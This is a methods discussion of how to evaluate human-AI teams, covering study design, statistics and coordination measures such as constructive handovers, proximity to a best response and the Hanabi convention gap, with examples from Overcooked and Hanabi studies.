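A bonus encourages people to try, and it should depend on the team's score because that is what the agent is supposed to improve. In the TALENTS study, participants received $7 plus up to $3 for performance. Li, Zhang and colleagues set a target for each kitchen and paid a bonus for reaching it. A target gives people little reason to keep trying once they have reached it or fallen too far behind.

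A cap can have the same effect. McDonald and Gonzalez paid $0.03 per dish over 20 episodes, up to $1.50, or 50 dishes. A team that delivers five dishes per episode reaches the cap after ten episodes and earns nothing more in the second half. The evaluator should set the cap high enough that hardly any team reaches it.

Exclusion rules remove people who weren't really taking part, but they can also remove inconvenient results. McDonald and Gonzalez excluded people who were inactive at least 97.5% of the time or who left the page for 90% of an episode. This left 23 of 29 people in the study with an agent and 36 of 40 in the study with human pairs.

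An exclusion rule is riskier if it depends on the outcome the researchers want to measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues recruited 148 students and excluded 18, some for incomplete answers and some for giving zero points on every question. Zeros can mean that a participant skipped the questionnaire, but they can also mean that the participant thought the agents were very bad. An inactive player may also have given up because their partner kept blocking the way. It is safer to exclude a person's games with all agents than to exclude only the bad games, and to repeat the analysis with everyone included.

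TALENTS excluded the games of inactive players and the questionnaires of people who failed trap questions, which check whether participants are reading the text. The published statistics suggest how many people remained. A standard analysis of this design, with N people in three kitchens, has 2 × (N − 3) error degrees of freedom. The papers report 166 for the score and 122 for the ratings, which corresponds to about 86 and 64 people. If that is right, the score analysis is missing more than a quarter of the 119 participants, and the ratings analysis is missing nearly half. The difference the study found may still be real, but there is less evidence for it than a sample of 119 would provide.

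### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Researchers pre-register a study by publishing a dated plan before they collect the data. The plan should name the main comparison, the main measure, the number of participants, the exclusion rules and the analysis. This helps prevent researchers from stopping recruitment when the results happen to look good, or choosing an exclusion rule because it makes their favoured agent win.

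Possible comparisons add up quickly. In the TALENTS study, three agents form three pairs, and comparing each pair on the score and five ratings would take 18 tests. If the agents didn't differ at all, running those tests at the usual 5% level would produce 0.9 false alarms on average.

A simple correction divides 0.05 by the number of measures. With six measures, an overall difference between the agents would need a p-value below 0.0083. The TALENTS score result passes (0.003), while fluency (0.02) and trust (0.04) don't. The evidence that people scored more with TALENTS is therefore stronger than the evidence that they trusted it more. If the researchers name one main measure in advance, it doesn't need the correction, and they can present the others as exploratory.

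### How many people a comparison needs

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose everybody plays with agents A and B, and the evaluator calculates each person's score with A minus their score with B. Let d be the true average of these differences, divided by their standard deviation. For a two-sided test at the 5% level that detects the difference 80% of the time (80% power), the approximate number of people is

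n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of half a standard deviation, n = 7.84 / 0.25 ≈ 31.4. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the same data, so the study needs about 34 people.

If each person met only one agent, the study would need about 64 people per agent, or 128 in total, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in the scores. This equals half a standard deviation in the within-person differences if a person's scores with the two agents have a correlation of 0.5, because the differences then vary as much as the scores. The main argument for letting everyone meet every agent is that the study then needs fewer people.

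A study the size of You and colleagues', with 20 people who each play with both agents, has 80% power to detect only differences of about 0.66 standard deviations or more. The TALENTS study was large enough to detect smaller differences in the average across kitchens, but if 86 people remained, each kitchen had only about 29. The number in each kitchen matters because the average can hide a kitchen where the agent does badly. In Forced Coordination, for example, TALENTS averaged 28 points with unfamiliar software partners, while the best response averaged 70.

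### Why 200 games are not 200 independent results

More games per person cannot fully replace more people. A skilled player tends to do well in every game, so their tenth game adds less information than a first game with somebody new. Suppose n people play m games each with an agent, and any two games by the same person have a correlation of ρ. For estimating the agent's average score, the data is worth

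n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent games. With 20 people, ten games each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 200 / 5.5 ≈ 36. An analysis that treats the 200 games as independent makes the margin of error less than half as wide as it should be. Even if the 20 people played forever, the total would never exceed 20 / 0.5 = 40. By contrast, 100 people who play two games each also produce 200 games, but these are worth about 133 independent ones.

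The formula applies to one agent's average. When everyone plays with both agents, a person's general skill cancels out of the comparison. But people can also differ in which agent suits them, and more games from the same people don't reduce the uncertainty this causes. The simplest solution is to average each person's games with each agent and then compare those averages, so that each person contributes one difference.

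The problem is worse if some people play far more than others. HanabiData, a public collection of Hanabi games between people and three rule-based agents, has 15,472 human plays from 228 participants, only 48 of whom played with all three agents. Fukushima and colleagues found that two participants supplied 53% of the plays, while the median participant played two games. If people's averages differ much more than chance within their games would explain, an average that weights every play equally is no more precise than an average over about seven people.

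Fukushima and colleagues also checked how much the comparisons between agents depended on those two participants. People's plays failed 14.4% of the time with the Full agent and 34.4% with Outer, a difference of 20.0 points that fell only to 19.1 without the two participants. The failure rate was 3.3 points lower with Full than with Intentional (95% interval 0.3 to 6.2), but without the two participants this difference shrank to 1.7 points and the interval included zero. Even with thousands of plays, the researchers therefore couldn't tell whether Full or Intentional was the better partner.

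An evaluator can fix the number of games per person so that frequent players don't count more in the average. For existing data, it helps to calculate the result twice, first weighting every game equally and then every person equally. If the results differ, the evaluator should say which one answers the study's question. The average over games describes the games in the collection, while the average over people is closer to what a typical participant experienced.

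### The first game and the twentieth

People learn during a study, and what they learn depends on the partner. In the studies by McDonald and Gonzalez, each person played 20 episodes with the same partner. The 18 pairs of people improved steadily, while the 23 human-agent teams showed no significant change. People may still have been learning with the agent, since over time they delivered a larger share of a roughly constant total of dishes.

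McDonald and Gonzalez explain that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid any improvement in the person's play. The bonus may have contributed to the change in roles if some people thought that only their own deliveries counted. McDonald and Gonzalez present these studies as demonstrations of their software. They recruited the two groups separately, so other differences between the groups could also have affected the results.

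The first game matters most for an agent that meets a new person every time, such as a robot that helps visitors, while later games matter more for an assistant that someone uses every day. An agent with a rigid but predictable routine may do badly at first and well later, so an average over all games depends partly on how many games the researchers included.

An evaluator can report both in the same study:

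- For the first meeting, use only the first agent that each person met and only the first scored game, and state how much practice came before it. People later in the study have already learned from other agents.
- For the later score, have each person play a fixed number of games in a row with an agent, and average a block chosen in advance, such as the last five.
- Show the average for every game in between, with a margin of error calculated over people. Compare how much people improved with each agent, because two agents with equal averages may be heading in different directions.

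The first-meeting comparison needs many more people because it compares different people, not the same person with different agents. If 119 people start with one of three agents, each agent gets about 40 first meetings, fewer than the 64 needed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. The evaluator can use a larger sample or accept detecting only large differences at first meeting.

HanabiData is poorly suited to studying learning. Only ten people played at least ten games with one of the agents, and Fukushima and colleagues' model of how play changed with experience gave no usable result. The original study also used five fixed decks for people's first games, so comparing first games with later ones mixes the effect of experience with the effect of the cards.

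### Studies with language agents

The studies above tested trained or rule-based agents, but their designs also apply to language agents. The real-time Overcooked study by Liu and colleagues (2023) used a within-person design, but with 15 people per kitchen, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more in any one kitchen. The customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues (2026) had far more participants than the TALENTS study but tested only one agent, so it can't show whether another agent would serve people better.

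The within-person design is harder to use for conversational tasks. A person can cook in the same kitchen with three agents, but once one assistant has helped them solve a mathematics problem, they know the answer when they meet the next. Each person therefore needs a different task for every agent, and the evaluator has to rotate the tasks across agents so that no agent gets easier ones than the others.

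The agent may also change during the study. A trained network stays the same, but a company can update or slow down a model it hosts. If the evaluator tests agent A in the first week and agent B in the second, such a change can look like a difference between the agents. Testing both agents throughout the study guards against this. With code agents, different participants should play with different programs written by the same model, just as participants in the study with six methods met agents from different training runs. Otherwise, the study may show only whether one program's convention suits people.

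## Measuring more than the final score

Even a well-run study with people usually ends by comparing team scores, which don't show how the partners earned them. If a person and an agent deliver five soups, the agent may have made all five alone, or the person may have spent the round working around an agent that kept blocking the way. The total can also stay steady while the division of work changes, as it did in the studies by McDonald and Gonzalez.

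Counting each player's deliveries and idle time is an easy improvement on the final score alone, but it doesn't show whether the players coordinate. Two cooks who each make half the soups at opposite ends of the kitchen have equal shares without ever helping each other. To measure coordination, an evaluator has to look at how each player's actions affect the other's.

### Whether partners use each other's work

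Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, count how often one player's action makes a later action by the other possible. For every action, they list what must be true beforehand (its preconditions) and what it makes true (its effects). Picking up an onion from a counter requires an onion on that counter, and putting one there makes this true. An action a by the giver and a later action b by the receiver are interdependent if

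add(a) ⊆ pre(b)

where add(a) is the set of facts that a makes true and pre(b) is the set of facts that b requires. Such a handover is constructive if it also passes two checks:

- The object ends up as part of the goal. An onion that goes into a soup counts, but one that stays on the counter doesn't.
- The object doesn't go back and forth. The giver must not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before.

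The researchers also record offers, meaning actions the partner could build on, and how many of these offers the partner ignores. The method works in any task where software can list what each action requires and changes.

Biswas and colleagues applied it to four Overcooked agents: fictitious co-play (FCP), COLE, MEP and HSP. All four were trained by reinforcement learning with a varied population of partners, and none contains a language model. The agents played in two layouts, Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where either cook can.

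In Counter Circuit, the researchers first paired the agents with a scripted cook that puts onions on the middle counter for its partner to collect. COLE ignored 89% of these offers, so its games averaged 0.6 constructive handovers, compared with about 4.4 if both cooks had followed the plan. HSP and FCP ignored every offer and scored nothing, so their scores alone would have revealed the problem. But COLE still scored 36 points and MEP 43, and a reader who saw only those scores might have thought these agents were cooperating.

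The researchers then recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31, of whom five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. Almost two thirds of the 36 had never played Overcooked. The averages with people were:

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score / constructive handovers / human offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score / constructive handovers / human offers ignored |
|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 / 1.9 / 70% | 56.9 / 11.4 / 38% |
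| MEP | 50.0 / 0.9 / 82% | 44.1 / 8.7 / 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 / 1.4 / 81% | 60.6 / 12.1 / 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 / 1.0 / 98% | 35.3 / 7.1 / 37% |

In Counter Circuit, the correlation between score and constructive handovers was only 0.19, so the score is a weak indicator of how much the partners used each other's work. When each played with a copy of itself, COLE and HSP both scored 120 in this kitchen, but COLE's games contained 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP's only 1.8.

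In Forced Coordination, the correlation was 0.81, and Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable substitute for their measure when the task requires cooperation. The layout of the kitchen explains much of this agreement. For all four agents, the averages come to about four handovers per 20-point soup, which matches the three onions and one dish that must cross the divider. The number of handovers therefore rises with the number of soups, whether the cooks work together smoothly or keep each other waiting.

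More handovers don't necessarily mean better teamwork. In Counter Circuit, teams with FCP had the most constructive handovers per soup, at about 0.9, but the lowest score. Two cooks who divide the kitchen sensibly may need few handovers. The share of ignored offers is easier to interpret, because an agent that leaves 98% of a person's onions on the counter is clearly not responding to them. But people sometimes put an onion down only to free their hands, and the method counts this as an offer too.

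Developers can also use the measure in training. When Biswas and colleagues added 0.3 times the handover count to the reward, three of the agents learned to hand over more often without losing points on the task. For an agent trained this way, the count is no longer independent evidence of cooperation, so the evaluator needs another measure.

### How close an agent comes to the best response

A score of 45 can be poor with one partner and excellent with another. If a cook only ever brings dishes, no teammate could achieve much with them. In *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the score is therefore divided by what the best response to the same partner would earn:

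proximity = J(π, p) / J(BR(p), p)

Here π is the agent, p is the partner, J is the average score of a pair, and BR(p) is the policy that scores highest with p. A proximity of 1 means no other agent could score higher on average with this partner.

Suppose two agents each play with a versatile cook and with one who only brings dishes. The proximity is in brackets:

| Partner | Best response | Agent A | Agent B |
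|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile cook | 200 | 160 (0.80) | 120 (0.60) |
| Cook who only brings dishes | 50 | 10 (0.20) | 45 (0.90) |
| Average | | 85 (0.50) | 82.5 (0.75) |

Agent A has the higher average score because more points are available with the versatile cook, but Agent B has the higher average proximity because it scores close to the maximum possible with the limited cook. If both kinds of partner matter equally, B is the better choice.

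The method needs partners whose best responses are known, so Wang and colleagues train both together:

1. They give one player extra rewards or penalties for certain events in the game, which makes it prefer a particular way of playing. The other player receives only the ordinary reward and learns an approximate best response.
2. They repeat this with many different rewards.
3. From the resulting partners, they select a set whose best responses differ as much as possible. Partners who behave differently but call for the same response would test the same skill twice.
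4. They add earlier versions of the selected partners, with which the best response earns about half as much, to represent weaker players.

Because the best response is only approximate, the proximity can be too high. If training the best response stopped at 150 points when 200 were possible, an agent that scores 120 gets a proximity of 0.8 instead of 0.6. Wang and colleagues average the results with the inter-quartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters. This limits the effect of outliers but can also hide partners with whom the agent fails completely, so the lowest values are worth reporting separately.

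To check the method against human play, the researchers ranked five training methods by their results with people and with three kinds of software partner. In Counter Circuit, the ranking by proximity matched the human ranking exactly. The rank correlation with the human results was 0.60 when a human proxy was the partner and 0.10 with ordinary self-play agents. One method came last with every kind of partner, which inflates these two correlations. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.2 for the human proxy and −0.8 for the self-play agents, which nearly reversed the human ranking of the other four methods. In Coordination Ring, the human proxy did as well as the new partners, with a correlation of 0.90 for both. These results are encouraging for the method, but they come from only two kitchens.

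Nobody can train a best response to a real person, because the person would have to play thousands of games. A human proxy can provide an approximate reference instead. With the two-player Hanabi proxies by Dizdarević and colleagues, the Off-Belief Learning agent scored 93% as many points as a best response trained to play with a model that imitates the players in the full dataset. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44% as many when told the conventions. Conversations with customers have no such reference, because training a best response requires a simulator that can run very many games with little compute.

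### How the convention gap works

Proximity shows how much an agent loses with a partner, but not whether the two understand each other's signals. In Hanabi, Fukushima and colleagues measure something closer to this with the convention gap. For every card that somebody plays, they calculate how likely it was to fail if the hints meant only what they literally said. They then compare this with how often the cards really failed:

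gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

N is the number of cards played, pᵢ is the literal failure probability of card i, and yᵢ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it fitted. A gap of +20 percentage points means the failure rate was 20 points lower than the literal hints predicted.

In the researchers' worked example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The stacks contain another blue 2 and blue 3. That leaves these copies unseen:

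| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Of the eight cards it could be, three fit (the red 2 and the two blue 4s) and five don't, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If the card fits, it counts as +62.5 points in the average that gives the gap, and if it fails, it counts as −37.5. When hints carry only their literal content, these cancel out on average, because 3/8 × 62.5 = 5/8 × 37.5.

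The example assumes that the player knows nothing about the other cards in their hand. If they knew that one of those was a blue 4, only seven possibilities would remain for this card and five of them would fail. The full calculation therefore goes through every possible hand x that fits the hints:

p = Σ W(x) over hands in which the card would fail / Σ W(x) over all possible hands

where W(x) is the number of ways to deal that hand from the unseen cards.

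Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their visible result, such as which cards a hint points out. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets this condition. One who prefers to hint playable cards doesn't.
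- The player acts only on the record of the game, without help from chat messages or a glimpse of their own cards.

Under these conditions, the partner would have been equally likely to make the same choices with any deal that fits the record. Those choices therefore don't make one deal more probable than another, and the literal calculation gives the true probability of failure. The researchers also simulated partners who meet all three conditions, and the gap was −0.01 points over 2.06 million plays.

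A gap that differs from zero by more than chance therefore shows that at least one condition failed. If the shuffle was fair and the player had no outside information, the partner's choices must have depended on the hidden cards in some further way. That can happen without a convention that both players know. For example, a partner who likes to hint playable cards can produce a positive gap if the player habitually plays whatever was hinted. The gap also doesn't measure how much information the choices carried.

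### Gaps with people and between agents

Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap for the public and simulated games that they also used to compare scoring rules, counting only the people's own plays in the games with an AI:

| | Cards played | Literal failure probability | Failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
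| Two rule-based agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The published gaps come from unrounded figures. The human pairs played on hanab.live using its published conventions, so their gap is probably larger than casual players' would be.

The gap between rule-based agents is small because in 82% of their plays the card was certain to fit, and such a card adds zero whatever the partner meant. Among the uncertain cards, the gap was −3.5 points for the agents, +25.2 for people with an AI partner and +45.2 for human pairs. The negative figure comes from the risk-taking agent Flawed.

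The games between people also suggest that the players went beyond the literal meaning of the hints. If they had always played the card that was safest by the literal calculation, 15.6% of their plays would have failed instead of 5.3%. When they played cards that no hint had pointed out, only 22.3% failed, although the literal calculation predicted 68.5%. With an AI partner, such cards failed 84.3% of the time, more often than the predicted 72.2%. People may have read a meaning into the AI's choices that wasn't there, but the gap can't establish this.

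The gap also depended on which of the three AIs a person played with:

| AI partner | Literal failure probability | Failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took about the same literal risk with each partner, so bolder play can't explain why their cards failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Differences between participants don't explain it either, because among those who played with both agents, the gap averaged 16.0 points larger with Full than with Outer (95% interval 12.2 to 19.8). The order of Full and Intentional depends on whether every play or every participant counts equally, so the researchers don't rank them.

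The likely reason is that Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt the move they want the person to make, while Outer gives facts the person doesn't yet have. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities over the person's whole hand (39.0%, compared with 36.5% for Full and 36.2% for Intentional), so an evaluator who measured only the literal information in the hints would have picked Outer, the least helpful partner. When people responded to a hint by playing a card, the card failed 30.8% of the time after a hint from Outer and only 7.6% after one from Full.

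### Why a larger gap is not better play

Off-Belief Learning provides a series of agents that increasingly read past moves for more than their literal content. Fukushima and colleagues had each level play 1,000 games with a copy of itself:

| Level | Literal failure probability | Failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
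| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The gap rises at every level, as expected if it reflects how much the agents infer from each other's choices. From level 2 on, however, the failure rate hardly changes. The gap keeps growing because the agents play cards that look riskier by the literal calculation, and their inferences keep nearly all of these plays safe. The large gaps don't show that a person could follow the same signals, because each agent was playing with copies of itself. Each level is also represented by only one trained agent.

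The gap can never exceed the average literal failure probability, so a cautious player always has a small gap. In the games with people, Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 points, but 15.4% of them failed. Intentional and Outer almost never played an uncertain card, so their gaps were zero and they almost never failed. A larger gap also doesn't guarantee a higher score. People had a larger gap with Full than with Intentional when every play counted equally, but teams with Intentional had the higher strict score.

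A gap near zero can also result from two errors that cancel out. When a level 1 agent played in the first seat with a level 5 agent, the overall gap on its plays was +0.1, but cards no hint had pointed out had a gap of −19.5, while the others had small positive gaps. The evaluator should report the gap separately for cards with no hint, one hint and several hints, along with the failure rate and the share of plays that were certain to succeed.

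### What the gap showed about language models

In their experiment with language models, Fukushima and colleagues paired a reimplementation of Full with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-A3B. The last two played with and without written-out reasoning, which made five setups of 50 games each. The results are only a first indication because of the round limit and the notes carried between games.

Full's own plays had positive gaps with all five setups, from +11.8 points (Qwen3.6-A3B without written-out reasoning) to +37.8 (GPT-5.4-mini with it). The models' choices of hint therefore depended on Full's cards beyond the hints' literal content. The models may simply have preferred to hint playable cards, which suits a partner who reads every hint as a suggestion.

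The models' own plays show much less, because the models rarely took a risk. At least 96% of the cards played by GPT-5.4 and by GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning were certain to fit. Their gaps were therefore close to zero, and would have been even if Full's hints had implied a great deal. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning played 56 uncertain cards, and 76.8% of them failed, compared with a predicted 71.9%, so there is no sign that it got more from Full's hints than their literal content. Only Qwen3.6-A3B without reasoning had a gap clearly above zero (+5.8 points), based on 17 uncertain cards.

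This caution also meant that Full did most of the scoring. GPT-5.4 took 1,341 turns in its games with Full but played only 158 cards and discarded 755. Full played 391 cards in the same number of turns. Nearly a fifth of those failed, but Full still placed about two thirds of the cards that ended up on the stacks. Neither the team score nor GPT-5.4's seemingly excellent failure rate of 0.6% would have shown this division of labour.

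To find out whether a model understands a partner's hints, an evaluator needs positions where waiting hurts the team, for example because it has no information tokens left and a discard might lose an important card. If the model still plays only cards it is certain are playable, the evaluator can at least conclude that it isn't using any other information in the hints.

### What people think of their partner

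None of these measures shows whether people would want to work with the agent again. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play with a rule-based agent and a learned one without telling them which was which. They recorded the score and asked people about each agent's performance, teamwork, trustworthiness and understandability, and which agent they preferred. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent and generally viewed the learned one negatively.

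The preference doesn't extend to all learned agents. In a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people played four games with one of eight agents and four with another. The first game with each agent didn't count, and participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score. Off-Belief Learning agents got some of the highest teamwork ratings. Two other learned agents, trained with other-play and a related method, got low ratings even though they had the best cross-play scores with other agents.

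The team's score correlated only weakly with the teamwork rating. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in the ratings. The agents' cross-play scores with other kinds of agent had no significant correlation with the ratings. Seven agents are too few to rule out a relationship in general, but the result shows that developers can't assume people will like the agent that does best with other software.

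Obvious mistakes seem to matter more. Participants could press a button whenever they found the agent's last move questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the agent should have known the card wouldn't fit. Agents that more often discarded a card they knew to be playable also got lower ratings. Siu and colleagues estimate a drop of 9 points on a 35-point scale for every additional percentage point of such discards. No agent except the random one made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. The button would be useful in any study because it links people's dissatisfaction to particular moves.

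Ratings and scores sometimes agree. In Wang and colleagues' Overcooked study with people, participants' rankings of the agents generally matched the scores. A bad partner in Overcooked gets in the way, and players can see that the team delivers fewer soups as a result, whereas a Hanabi player may have trouble telling whether a low score comes from the partner or the cards.

Researchers have less evidence on how people rate language models as partners. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) introduces two questionnaires for this purpose. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers the partner's behaviour in a single task, with questions based on eight qualities of a good partner, such as making its intentions clear, knowing its limits, being predictable and accepting direction. The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the person feels part of a team. It covers the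 person's contributions as well as the AI's, because people who merely watch an AI work are unlikely to feel part of one.

The researchers tested the questionnaires in three studies with 409 people in total. One study used a cooperative card game, one a language model, and one a decision-support system. Overall, both scales distinguished better from worse partners. The questionnaires also have versions for human partners, so an evaluator can ask the same questions about a language model and a person.

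A validated questionnaire makes ratings easier to compare, but the ratings still don't measure success. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, people often thought the agent had succeeded when the software recorded a failure. Some customers may have left happy without noticing that the agent had changed the wrong order. An evaluator therefore needs to record both judgements for every conversation and read the conversations where the two differ.

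### Choosing a measure

Records of every action, with the time and the player, are enough to calculate most of these measures after the games. Proximity also requires a trained best response, and ratings have to come from the participants soon after they play. The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the team achieve? | Team score | Share of lost games |
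| Who does the work? | Each player's share of the successful actions | Idle time and failed actions |
| Do the partners use each other's work? | Constructive handovers and ignored offers | Whether one player could do the task alone |
| Could another agent have done better with this partner? | Proximity to the best response | Lowest values, and how the best response was trained |
| Do a partner's choices carry more than their literal content? | Convention gap | Failure rate and share of certain plays |
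| Do people want to work with the agent? | Ratings and direct preferences | Team score, and the moves people objected to |

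## Comparing results with people and results with copies

An agent's score with people is hard to interpret on its own. The obvious comparison is with the agent's score when paired with a copy of itself, since the difference seems to show what the agent loses when a person replaces the copy. This comparison works only if everything except the partner stays the same, including the agent, its scaffold, the task, the time limit and the scoring rule. The evaluator also needs a third score, from pairs of people doing the same task.

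### Why two scores are not enough

Suppose an agent scores 18 with a copy and 12 with a person. The fall of 6 points may mean that the agent and the person misunderstand each other, or only that the person is a weaker player than the copy. The score of two people together helps to separate these explanations. In the table, the same agent meets three different groups of people and gets the same result each time:

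| Two copies | Two people | Agent and person | Midpoint of the first two | Loss compared with the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| 18 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| 18 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If every player contributed the same number of points with any partner, a mixed team would score halfway between two copies and two people. In the first row, the people are nearly as good as the agent, so their weaker play explains only 1 of the 6 points. The other 5 are lost because the agent and the person don't work well together. In the last row, the people are such weak players that the whole fall is what one would expect from their skill. As a formula,

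loss = ½ [J(A, A) + J(H, H)] − J(A, H)

where J is the average score of a pair, A is the agent and H is a person from the group in the study. J(A, H) averages over both seatings.

The midpoint is only a rough guide, because players' contributions rarely just add up. If the slower player sets the pace, a mixed team in the first row should score 16, and the loss is 4. If a strong player can do most of the work, the team should score 18, and the loss is 6. The loss also doesn't show who is at fault. Copies may score 18 partly because they share habits, and people may score 16 partly for the same reason, so a mixed team can lose both advantages.

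The loss is less certain than any of the three averages. If each average has a standard error of 1 point and they are independent, the standard error of the loss is √(¼ + ¼ + 1) ≈ 1.2 points, and a loss of 5 points has a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 7.4. The mixed games contribute most to this uncertainty, so it makes sense to use more participants in them than in the human pairs.

Another way to divide the fall is to use the best response, meaning the partner that would score highest with these people. If that partner could earn only 15, no agent could have avoided losing 3 of the 6 points, and a better agent could recover the other 3. Developers often want to know how much a better agent could gain, but estimating this requires a human proxy.

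### The first comparison in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues, who built the simplified Overcooked, tested agents with copies of themselves, with a human model and with real people. They recorded pairs of people in the five standard kitchens, with 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen. They then trained two imitation models on separate halves of these games. Agents could train with one model, and the other stood in for a person in the test.

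Some of the agents trained only with other agents, either by self-play or together in a population of three. Another, called the human-aware agent here, trained with the first imitation model. The researchers also trained an agent with the test model itself. This gave that agent an unfair advantage but showed roughly how well an agent could do with that partner.

The agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test model, where they often did no better than an agent that imitated people. Part of this drop came from the test model's weak play, since even the reference agent scored less with it than the self-play agents did with their copies. But the self-play agents scored well below the reference agent with the same partner, and the partner's weak play can't explain that gap. The human-aware agent came closer to the reference agent's score.

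With real people, the pattern was similar but weaker. Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The human-aware agent outscored the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the remaining two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). The researchers also describe how the agents behaved in three of the kitchens, though as observations and not as measurements:

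| Kitchen | Agents trained without human data | Human-aware agent with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Insisted on one route to the serving counter, even with a person in the way | Outscored the other agents and pairs of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one | Outscored both from one seat; from the other, had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner |
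| Coordination Ring | Expected everyone to go round in one direction and kept colliding until the person gave way | Outscored both |

In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitation model was a poor model of people. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the human-aware agent did less well there.

The comparison is not an exact partner swap, for several reasons. After the human study, the researchers improved the agents' training settings and repeated the simulations but not the games with people, so the agents that played with copies differed slightly from those that played with people. The human pairs played games of about 1,200 steps, and the researchers counted their points at step 400. A pair that knew the game would end then could have hurried to deliver one more soup. When preparing the human games for training, the researchers also dropped those that scored less than about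 what one person could achieve alone. If the baseline comes from the remaining games, it overstates how well an average pair plays.

They also removed 41 games between people and agents. Many participants had apparently been testing the agent's limits, for example by getting in its way, instead of trying to score. Without these exclusions, the human-aware agent's advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

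### Swapping the agent instead of the partner

Later studies with people mostly keep the same human partner and vary the agent. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by several methods. Agents trained with fictitious co-play delivered significantly more soups with people than agents trained with self-play, population training or a human model (p < 0.001 for each). They had also come first with a human proxy and with unfamiliar agents, so in this study the best agent with software partners was also the best with people.

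The study can't show how many points each agent lost by playing with a person. Games between agents lasted 540 steps, while games with people lasted only 300. With the human proxy, fictitious co-play averaged 10.6 deliveries, or about 5.9 per 300 steps, but this scaling is inexact because shorter games spend a larger share of their time waiting for the first soup. Participants also played only with agents, so there is no score for two people under the same conditions. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) follows the same pattern, with 40 people who each played with six agents. Such designs are useful for choosing an agent, but they don't measure the effect of replacing a copy with a person.

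A human baseline, where researchers have one, isn't an upper limit on a mixed team's score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) reports that its Overcooked agent exceeded human-level performance when it played with real users. An agent can be fast and tidy enough to make up for some misunderstandings, so a mixed team that outscores two people may still lose points to poor coordination. Researchers can detect that loss only by comparing the team's score with the agent's score with copies or a best response.

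### What studies of language agents compare

Language agents can work with people on a wider range of tasks, but their benchmarks often change other things along with the partner. *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark from Meta, has 100,000 household tasks in ordinary language. According to the survey *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025), the tasks take place in 60 simulated houses with 5,819 different objects. Some tasks have no constraints, while others depend on where things go, the order of the steps or differences between the partners. The benchmark has automated tests and a system that lets people take part. The survey reports a gap between language-model planners and human collaborators, but the models date from 2024, so the result may not describe current ones. The gap also reflects everything else a household task requires besides coordination, such as finding objects and recovering from a dropped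 object.

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) tests whether adding a person helps. A person and an agent work together on a travel plan, an analysis of a table or the related-work section of a paper, and either can act or send a message at any time. In the automated condition, the agent works alone. When real users judged the results, the best collaborative agents beat their fully autonomous counterparts in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for tables and 66% for related work.

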